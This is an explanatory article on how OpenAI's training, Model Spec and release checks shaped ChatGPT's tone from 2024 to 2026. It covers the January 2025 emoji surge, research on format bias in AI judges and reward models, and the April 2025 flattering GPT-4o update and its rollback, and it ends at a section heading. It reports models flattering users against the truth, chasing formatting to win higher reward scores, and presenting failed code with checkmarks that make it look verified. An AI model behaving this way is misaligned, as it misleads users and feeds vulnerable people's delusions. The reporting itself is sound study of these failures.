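# Emoji, warmth and personality changes in ChatGPT, and how users reacted, 2024–2026

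## How OpenAI sets and tests ChatGPT's manner

ChatGPT is an AI chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. It uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, to write replies. OpenAI has updated or replaced that model many times, and each change can alter what ChatGPT can do and how it sounds, including how friendly it is, how long its replies are and how many emojis it uses. By April 2025 about 500 million people were using it every week, so a change of tone reached many people at once.

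Users have complained both that ChatGPT flatters them too much and that it is too cold. In April 2025 they objected to excessive praise from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less, and many users disliked that model too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported that users mocked the updated GPT-4o for telling them they were geniuses, and that some GPT-5 users felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a user revolt, partly over the "comparatively cold personality" of the newer GPT-5.2.

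OpenAI collected users' ratings throughout and tried new versions on some users before release, but it still misjudged some changes. Perhaps the ratings captured something other than what people wanted over time, or perhaps the people who hated the flattery and the people who missed GPT-4o were different people. Warmth and sycophancy can occur separately. Warmth is a friendly, caring and encouraging manner, while sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth or their own interests.

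How ChatGPT sounds in a given conversation depends on the model's training, the standing instructions OpenAI sends it, and the user's settings.

### Post-training and reward signals

A model first learns from a broad range of text and can then continue almost any kind of writing in almost any voice. Post-training then shapes how it answers and behaves. OpenAI explained its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a May 2, 2025 post about the flattering update.

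OpenAI begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, and learns to produce similar ones. Whoever writes or picks those responses also shapes the model's manner. If they tend to open with a compliment, the model's answers will too.

OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI gives them scores, called reward signals. OpenAI adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This can make the model more cheerful or terse without anyone telling it to be, if responses in that style score well.

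OpenAI says it tries to measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules, and liked by users, among other things. No single score covers all of these. Some scores can come from reward models, which learn from the preferences of people or other AI systems to grade answers automatically. Others use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give individual answers in ChatGPT.

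OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of how it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, 2025, it said it ordinarily used these ratings to teach its models. Three days later, it said the April update had added a reward signal based on them. Both statements can be true if earlier versions used the ratings in some other way.

The weights matter as much as the signals. OpenAI gave no formula, but the simplest arrangement would be a weighted sum of two scores:

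total = *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × approval

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and training scores each possible answer with weight *w* on quality and 1 − *w* on approval. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With *w* at 0.8, the frank answer totals 0.80 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favors frankness. With *w* at 0.5, the totals are 0.65 and 0.75, so training favors flattery. The switch comes at *w* = 0.625, and it results only from the change in weight, since the quality and approval scores stay the same. OpenAI's early diagnosis of the April 2025 update was similar. It believed that several changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

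### The Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is written mainly for people (employees, users, developers and policymakers) and leaves out the training recipe. The company usually writes it to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do.

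The Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and users cannot override the highest ones. Tone and style are at the lowest level, "guidelines". These are the model's best guess for a user who has expressed no preference, and the model may depart from them on a hint that the user wants something else. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override them. So a model may grow chattier with a chatty user without changing its account of the facts. When the rule on warmth conflicts with the rule against lying, the Spec permits ordinary politeness but not white lies.

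When OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in early 2025, it described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The Spec discouraged sycophancy, as did later versions. OpenAI expanded its guidance on the default personality in September 2025, and in October it added a section against language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A year later, the company reorganized the whole document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version dropped most of the style rules.

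OpenAI gave several reasons why a model may not match its Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach a contrary habit, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios to measure how closely models match the Spec. A passage in the Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted on a given date, but much weaker evidence of how ChatGPT sounded.

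### System prompts and user settings

OpenAI can also change ChatGPT's manner without any training by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It did this on January 22, 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A new prompt is quick to deploy. When OpenAI decided to withdraw the April 2025 update, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst effects. It began restoring the older model on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

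Users can change ChatGPT's manner by writing custom instructions, letting it remember things from earlier conversations, or picking a preset, a ready-made style that replaces the default. By January 2026 they could also adjust warmth and emoji use in the settings menu. Users who do none of this get the default personality.

### The checks before release

OpenAI tests candidate versions in several ways before it releases an update. The description below is the company's own, from May 2025.

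Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They are easy to repeat, so OpenAI can use them to compare many versions of a model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that for the April 2025 update, engineers built many candidates and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. But these tests can only reveal faults that someone thought to test for, and OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test at the time.

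Experienced designers who know the Model Spec well also talk to each new model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They look for problems that automated tests and user trials might miss, and can notice that a model seems slightly off before anyone can say what is wrong. Their findings are a small group's judgments of taste, which are hard to weigh against favorable metrics.

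In May 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects like suicide and health. It measured invented facts and deception, though more to track progress than to block a release. It tested models that might count as frontier for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that harms well-meaning users by agreeing with everything they type could pass most of these tests.

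The last check is a small A/B test, in which OpenAI gives some users the new version and compares their feedback and usage with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This is the only check that involves ordinary users asking their own questions, but its overall results can hide a minority who strongly dislike the change. A short trial also can't show how people will feel about the new manner after months of use. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on good results from the offline tests and the A/B test, even though some expert testers were uneasy.

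### Different meanings of "users like it"

The measures in an A/B test are easy to confuse. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT what it thinks of the first chapter of her novel.

A user who clicks thumbs-up is approving of one answer at the moment of reading it. OpenAI finds these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it also found that they can favor agreeable answers, such as praise for the first chapter of a user's book.

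When ChatGPT offers a user two answers and the user picks one, the choice shows which answer the user liked better, but not whether either was good. If both answers are flattering, the user can only pick a flattering one.

Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI defended the practice in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

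That inference is shaky, because people return to things out of habit or loneliness as well as usefulness. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the participants who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more, but it does make frequent use a poor measure of benefit.

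The novelist might judge the model differently a year later, when she has finished or abandoned her book. This long-term satisfaction takes the longest to measure, and OpenAI may release several new versions of the model before it has a result. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and that August it wrote that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It did not describe the measure in either post.

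### The update of August 2024

OpenAI was relying on users' preferences well before the flattering update. In August 2024 it announced through ChatGPT's official X account that a new GPT-4o model had been running "since last week". People at the company told VentureBeat that the update was based on user feedback. In the release note, dated August 12, OpenAI said it had made the change because it had found, through experiments and qualitative feedback, a version that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer". It added that it would like to say exactly how the responses differed, but that how to measure and communicate such changes in detail was still a research problem.

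Ted Sanders of OpenAI had made the same point more bluntly a few days earlier, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reposted on his blog. Sanders wrote that training these models "can be more discovery than invention" and that the company often did not know exactly what would come out. He said OpenAI had long wanted to publish notes on how each model differed, but did not want to "give false confidence with a shallow story".

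OpenAI acknowledged that it could tell people preferred the new answers but couldn't specify why. They may have liked the accuracy, the length or a friendlier tone. If OpenAI cannot separate these, it cannot know which of them each update reinforces.

OpenAI said that by May 2025, a year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT, it had made five major updates to the model "focused on changes to personality and helpfulness", but it did not list them. The *Model Release Notes* record six general updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025. The September 2024 update, which concerned uploaded files and memory, is the most likely to have been left out of OpenAI's count. Each major update involved new post-training. OpenAI often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated the result.

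### Releases from 2024 to 2026

The table lists the main releases relevant to ChatGPT's manner. "Instant" is OpenAI's label for the quicker versions that answer without extended reasoning. Most entries come from the *Model Release Notes*, and the rest come from other sources. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes the arrival of GPT-5, and *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (Axios, 2025) covers GPT-5.1. For 2026, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a June update, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date the arrival of GPT-6 in ordinary chats. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a complaint about GPT-6.2.

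| Date | Release | Change in manner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2024 | GPT-4o update | Users "tend to prefer" it | OpenAI |
| January 29, 2025 | GPT-4o update | More emojis | OpenAI |
| March 27, 2025 | GPT-4o update | Fewer emojis, plainer layout | OpenAI |
| April 25, 2025 | GPT-4o update | Flattery; OpenAI starts the rollback three days later | OpenAI |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | Replaces GPT-4o, to many users' dismay | Willison |
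| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational, with more presets | Axios |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant, new system prompt | More conversational | OpenAI |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant update | More "measured and grounded" | OpenAI |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and sweeping declarations | OpenAI |
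| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant update | Fewer teasers at the end of answers | OpenAI |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant update | Fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant update | "More fun to talk to" | Gangwar |
| October 7, 2026 | GPT-6 in ordinary chats | Mixes text with visuals and interactive elements | OpenAI |
| Late November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Rarely uses people's names; a fix follows in December | Keverenge |

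## January to March 2025: more emojis, then fewer, and why judges reward formatting

GPT-4o began using more emojis after an update on January 29, 2025, and fewer after another on March 27. OpenAI has never explained the increase. One possible cause is format bias, in which the people or AI systems that judge a model's answers favor lists, bold text, emojis or length regardless of the content's quality. Researchers measured this bias in several AI judges in 2024.

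### More emojis in January

The January update to GPT-4o mainly extended the model's knowledge from November 2023 to June 2024 and, OpenAI reported, improved its results on images, mathematics and science. The last item in the release note was "Increased emoji usage". OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was now "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis, "perhaps particularly so" with people who used them too, and asked users to "let us know what you think".

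The word "perhaps" suggests that OpenAI was describing a habit it had noticed in the new model, not an exact rule it had set for when emojis should appear. The company did not say whether it wanted the habit. Early press coverage was mild. Neowin's *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use* presented the emojis as a way to make answers "a bit more colorful and engaging".

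### How users reacted

Many of the people who wrote about the update on OpenAI's community forum hated it. In the thread *Was anyone else's experience with GPT4o completely ruined after recent Update?*, a fiction writer posted samples from before and after the update. They came from a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and documents. Before the update, it wrote full paragraphs describing actions such as a character blushing and tapping on her tablet. Afterward, it wrote one-line paragraphs such as "And Joe? Joe was suffering." It also used so much bold, italic and capitalized text that long conversations became hard to read. When the writer told it to stop, ChatGPT apologized and promised to fix the problem, but kept doing it.

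Another user in the thread had relied on a brainstorming assistant that used to answer in level-headed paragraphs, but one of its new responses contained 43 emojis. The user gave it a thumbs-down and asked for another, which was almost identical and had 56. Custom instructions made no difference. The thumbs-down could not have helped either, because it does not change the model the user is talking to.

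When one user in the thread asked for a scene in Chaucer's English, ChatGPT wrote it in Middle English but kept the same clipped, one-line paragraphs. Others said the update had spoiled their copywriting, work emails or daily summaries for a memoir, and at least one canceled a subscription. Some also blamed it for problems unrelated to formatting, such as stricter content filters and faulty memory. Several users noticed that OpenAI had taken down the release note and hoped this meant the update would be reversed. The January entry now appears in the company's *Model Release Notes*.

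Bold text annoyed people as much as emojis did. In the thread *Text and emoji formatting*, a user who liked to discuss philosophy complained that ChatGPT put 95% of its text in bold and used emoji numerals instead of ordinary ones. ChatGPT had saved to its memory a request to avoid bold and emojis, but it kept using both. The user asked OpenAI for formatting settings. Another user there objected to the model's chummy praise, a complaint that became much more common in April.

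Some of the people who complained liked emojis in moderation. The user who opened the thread *Excessive Emoji Tsunami in ChatGPT Conversations* enjoyed and used smileys that expressed a mood, but found the rockets, flames and checkmarks childish. This user didn't want to apply the usual fix of telling ChatGPT to be strictly professional, because a personal tone helped with creative work. A programmer in the thread said that when ChatGPT repeatedly failed to fix a mistake in some code, it would still list the reasons why the new version worked. It put a checkmark beside each reason, which made a wrong answer look verified.

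A Washington Post analysis of ChatGPT messages found an emoji in 70% of them and a checkmark in about a third, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

Far fewer of the forum's posts came from people who liked the change. In *How i can turn off emojis?*, one user wrote that some people found the emojis "fun and expressive" while others found them distracting or unprofessional. This user guessed that OpenAI had followed its users' preferences, and suggested that anyone who disagreed use the thumbs-down button or switch to a reasoning model. Instructions against emojis worked for a few responses and then stopped working. People who enjoy emojis have little reason to open a thread about them, so the forum is a poor guide to how many users disliked the emojis, though it records their reasons well.

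### Fewer emojis in March

OpenAI reversed direction on March 27. It announced the new GPT-4o on X with four short points, the last of which was "Fewer emojis" with an upside-down smiley (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*). OpenAI wrote in the release note that the model was slightly more concise and used fewer "markdown hierarchies". Markdown is a set of simple symbols that ChatGPT uses to produce headings, lists and bold text, so this meant fewer layers of headings and nested lists. OpenAI said early testers found the answers easier to read and "less cluttered", and it was curious whether users would agree.

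OpenAI didn't say whether the complaints had prompted the change. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the update "really big strides". Disotto, in *ChatGPT 4o just got better, although I'm yet to notice a difference*, expected most people not to notice it.

The plainer model ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on LM Arena (also called Chatbot Arena), a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* reported that the plainer model scored 30 points higher than the January version. On the usual scale for such ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, a 30-point lead means winning about 54% of the time.

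OpenAI had also improved the model's coding and instruction following, so the gain can't be attributed to fewer emojis. But it shows that a model could use fewer emojis and still win many votes.

### What voters on LM Arena preferred

Doubts about heavily formatted answers go back at least to 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the group that ran the site, opens with the question of why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". Some models may have been winning votes with their formatting.

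LMSYS used a statistical model that predicts each vote from which AI models wrote the answers and how the answers differed in length, headings, bold text and lists. This gives each AI model a score with style held constant. It also gives each style feature a coefficient, which is larger if the feature goes with more wins.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists (0.031). Headings and bold text had even smaller effects. Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The ChatGPT version of GPT-4o stayed first, so length and formatting alone do not explain its popularity at the time.

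In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the analysis, using an AI model to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for the number of emojis was close to zero (−0.0039), while length again had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Voters did respond to tone, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

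On average, then, LM Arena's voters liked cheerful answers but neither rewarded nor punished emojis much. Perhaps few people cared about emojis, or the votes of those who liked them and those who disliked them canceled out, which would fit the mixed opinions on the forum. Both LM Arena studies observed ordinary votes and did not compare versions of the same answer with different formatting, so a longer or more cheerful answer might also have been better in other ways.

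### Why AI judges reward formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did make that kind of controlled comparison, with AI judges, in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers that contained a given pattern, such as bold text, and made a second version of each with only the pattern removed. They showed seven judges 200 such pairs for each pattern. A judge with no format bias should choose the version with the pattern about half the time.

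Three of the judges picked the better of two answers by comparing them directly: GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model; Skywork-Critic, a language model trained specially for such choices; and the pairwise model. ArmoRM, OffsetBias and FsfairX are reward models, which score each answer separately. For Zephyr, a chat model, the researchers calculated a score from how much more likely its preference training had made each answer.

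The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the decorated version won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| Pairwise model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | – | 26.5 | 58 |
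| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |

(Zhang and colleagues give two conflicting figures for Zephyr and lists, 50% and 82%, so that cell is blank.)

Nearly all the judges favored bold text, but they split on emojis. GPT-4 Turbo chose the emoji version in 73.5% of the pairs, rated the rest as ties and never chose the plain version. FsfairX preferred the plain version 85% of the time. Training a model on GPT-4 Turbo's choices would probably make it use more emojis, and training it on FsfairX's would probably make it use fewer, even if the developer intended neither.

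Zhang and colleagues also looked at existing collections of judgments, including about 50,000 votes from LM Arena. Both GPT-4 and human voters tended to prefer longer answers with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, but the human voters did not, which agrees with the near-zero effect that Chen and colleagues later found.

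Formatting could outweigh content in GPT-4's judgments. One question was how long a shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. Two answers gave the correct length, about 148.5 meters, and GPT-4 ranked the one with the more rigorous working higher. When the researchers put some words of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 ranked that answer first.

Judges that score particular qualities seem less prone to favoring formatting. ArmoRM, which rates several aspects of an answer, was close to neutral on lists and emojis, though it strongly favored bold text. But removing one bias doesn't necessarily remove another. Other researchers had retrained FsfairX to correct several known biases, producing a version called OffsetBias. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

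### How a small bias enters a reward model

A reward model may learn to give credit for lists if the preferred answers in its training data often have them.

Zhang and colleagues tested how many biased examples it takes to make a reward model favor formatting. They began with a set of up to 71,600 comparisons, removed the ones that contained the pattern they were studying, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was almost neutral on lists, choosing the version with one 51% of the time. Then they added comparisons between two versions of the same answer, always marking the one with a list as better. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 examples, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% it chose them 77.5% of the time. For bold text, the same share of biased data raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

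The added examples were unusually clear because the two versions differed only in the pattern. In ordinary data, versions with different formatting also differ in other ways, so the pattern would be harder to learn. Still, a developer could easily overlook a hundred skewed examples among tens of thousands.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the model writes two answers. The plain one has a quality of 0.70. The other has bold text and a checkmark on every line but leaves out how long to wait, so its quality is 0.66. A reward model that measured only quality would score the plain answer higher, but this one adds 0.05 for formatting, which raises the decorated answer to 0.71. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to write decorated answers, and the effect builds up as the same thing happens with other questions.

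The bonus changes the winner only when the decorated answer is worse by less than 0.05. The reward model could therefore do well on a test where most pairs of answers differ clearly in quality. In training, though, it often compares several answers by one model to the same question, and these can be close in quality. As Zhang and colleagues point out, adding bold text is also easier for a model than giving better advice, so formatting is the quicker way to a higher score.

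### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Even so, the answers that reach users can change a great deal. Suppose that a share *p* of the model's answers contain emojis, and that the judge always picks one with emojis if it can. The chance that the user sees emojis is then the chance that at least one of the *n* answers has them:

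1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one answer in five has emojis and the model writes eight answers, the chance that at least one has emojis is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A judge that always prefers answers with emojis can therefore turn an occasional habit into a normal one.

Real reward models also respond to content, so the effect is smaller. Zhang and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling with a reward model they had biased toward bold text and lists. As *n* grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The shares also rose with the reward model they had not deliberately biased.

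### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the language model itself. It uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ( *η* × [ log(*π*(*w*) / *π*₀(*w*)) − log(*π*(*l*) / *π*₀(*l*)) ] )

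Here *w* is the preferred answer and *l* is the rejected one. *π* is the probability that the model being trained would write an answer, and *π*₀ is the same probability for a fixed reference copy, normally the model at the start of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *η* controls how far the model can move from the reference.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. In the kettle example, *w* is the decorated answer. If training doubles its probability and halves that of the plain answer, the loss falls to 0.626, with *η* at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used. The formula includes neither the qualities, 0.70 and 0.66, nor the scores, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.50. A bonus just large enough to decide a close comparison therefore produces a full preference for the decorated answer.

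A developer can do this once or repeatedly. In the one-off version, which researchers call offline, the model writes all its answers at the start, the reward model picks the best and worst answer to each question, and DPO trains the model on those pairs. In iterative DPO, the newly trained model writes new answers, the reward model picks the best and worst again, and DPO trains the model again. The second round starts with a model that already uses more formatting, and the reward model can pick its most heavily formatted answers as the best.

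Zhang and colleagues compared iterative and offline DPO using the reward model they had biased toward bold text and lists. Iterative DPO used 60,000 questions in three rounds of 20,000, while offline DPO used 60,000 at once. They also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model keeps writing answers and receiving scores throughout training. The last column of the table shows the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 judges answers.

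| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% |

After one round, the iterative model was about as biased as the offline one, though it had been trained on a third as many questions. Most of the later increase in bias came from repeating the cycle of writing and judging.

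The win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, but the score on a test of school mathematics rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%, and the score on a coding test slipped from 63.4% to 62.8%. Conversation can improve without raising scores on such tests, and some of the gain in win rate was probably real. But the judge was GPT-4, which favored bold text and lists, and the correction for length did not remove that bias.

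The models were small, at about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately biased the reward model. The experiment shows how training can amplify a format bias, but not how strong the effect was at OpenAI or any other company. In a separate test with offline DPO, however, a model used more bold text and lists even when the researchers had not deliberately biased the reward model.

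Zhang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Throwing out every comparison that involved bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model. Training the reward model to score quality and formatting separately worked much better. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on other comparisons. So developers could reduce the problem in 2024 if they knew which patterns to look for.

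### Does the bias persist?

Research from 2025 and 2026 found format bias in newer judges too, though people share some of it. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. AI judges and reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had also favored lists, choosing the answer with a list in 65.5% of the comparisons where only one answer had one.

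When the researchers asked people to judge the rewritten pairs, the reward models' scores conflicted with the majority's choices on lists in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate of the five features studied. The rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. A reward model that favors lists may therefore reflect a common human preference, which is harder to call an error, but it will still poorly serve a philosopher who wants plain paragraphs.

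Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a more serious problem, with AI judges giving style priority over factual accuracy and safety.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge's score was the share of times it chose markdown minus the share of times it chose plain prose, so zero would mean no preference. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

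As a check, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other judges between 73% and 97%. Two people judging 30 pairs is weak evidence of what readers want. But the results suggest that OpenAI's models differed greatly, since GPT-4 Turbo had shown strong preferences in the 2024 tests. Whether an AI judge would push a company's model toward heavy formatting depends on the judge.

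The largest recent study of human votes, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analyzed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site that works much like LM Arena. An answer with one standard deviation (a typical difference) more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. The figure was 9.1% for headings, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emojis. After accounting for length and language, it fell to 11% for bold text but barely changed for emojis, at 3.3%.

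The French voters slightly favored emojis, while LM Arena's voters had been neutral. In writing tasks, emojis were associated with 11.5% higher odds of a response being preferred, but they made almost no difference when people asked for an explanation or code. This result is exploratory because the researchers sorted the requests with simple keyword rules. It fits the views of forum users who accepted emojis in casual chat and hated them in serious work, though the fiction writers there hated them too.

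The results also varied with conversation length. In a model that included only formatting, bold text went with 30.1% higher odds after a single question but only 7.4% in longer conversations. For emojis, the figure rose from 2.4% to 6%. Perhaps people tire of bold text or judge the content more carefully as a conversation goes on. But users choose which conversations to continue, so other differences between the two groups could explain the drop for bold text.

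Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell whether formatting itself won votes or whether better answers also tended to be better formatted. Removing the influence of formatting moved the rankings slightly further from all seven independent tests of ability, though none of the differences was statistically conclusive. If that influence were pure bias, removing it should have moved the rankings closer. Bold text can help a reader find the important part of an answer, so rewarding it isn't always a mistake.

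Researchers were still trying to correct such biases in September 2026. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for reducing them in reward models, lists formatting and decorative emojis or exclamation marks among the influences to correct.

### What might explain the January emojis

OpenAI has not disclosed why emoji use rose, so format bias is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. If one of OpenAI's reward signals favored emojis even slightly, repeated training could have amplified that preference.

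GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored emojis in the controlled tests, so a similar AI judge could have pushed GPT-4o to use more of them. But OpenAI hasn't said which judges it used, and some reward models penalized emojis. Votes like those on LM Arena are a less likely source, because they hardly rewarded emojis. Ratings inside ChatGPT might have rewarded them more, since people there rate answers to their own everyday questions and many may have enjoyed a more playful tone.

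The increase in emojis could also have happened without biased judges. OpenAI may have decided that emojis made the model friendlier, or the ideal responses it used for training may have contained more of them.

The system prompt may also have played a part. One user in *Excessive Emoji Tsunami in ChatGPT Conversations* posted what they said was a new instruction to ChatGPT: "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." If the quote is accurate, the instruction would help explain why people who chatted casually got more emojis, and it would fit OpenAI's remark about people who used emojis themselves. It explains less well why the model kept sending emojis to people who had told it to stop.

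Whatever the cause, OpenAI reduced emoji use within eight weeks. It later gave users a setting for emojis, and in 2026 it again reduced them in the default personality.

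## April 2025: the GPT-4o update that flattered users

The March 27 update gave GPT-4o fewer emojis, but users soon complained that it flattered them. On April 22, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users found it too eager to please. Later that week OpenAI released another update. Users who tried it before its release had liked it, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days.

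### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It expected users to find the change subtle, so did little to announce it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company promised better science and mathematics, changes to how the model saved memories, and conversations that moved more actively toward "productive results". Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". By Saturday he had admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heaping praise) and promised a fix.

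OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used the model and what they thought of it. In response, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, as a stopgap. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, quoted Altman as saying that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though Altman thought parts of it were very good.

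On Monday the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Nick Turley, who was overseeing the update, recalled thinking. By Tuesday, April 29, free users had the older model back, and Altman expected paying users to have it later that day. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday and a much longer one on Friday, May 2. Willison (2025) found the first "relatively thin". He compared the second, which dealt with a fault in the model's personality, to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails.

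OpenAI restored the March version, which users had been complaining about on April 22. Employees called it GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted it among the versions that Altman had just described as sycophantic. Restoring an older version would have undone recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback made ChatGPT less flattering than it had been that weekend, but it did not end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these conversations went on for weeks or months, while the April version was available for only a few days.

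### What ChatGPT told people

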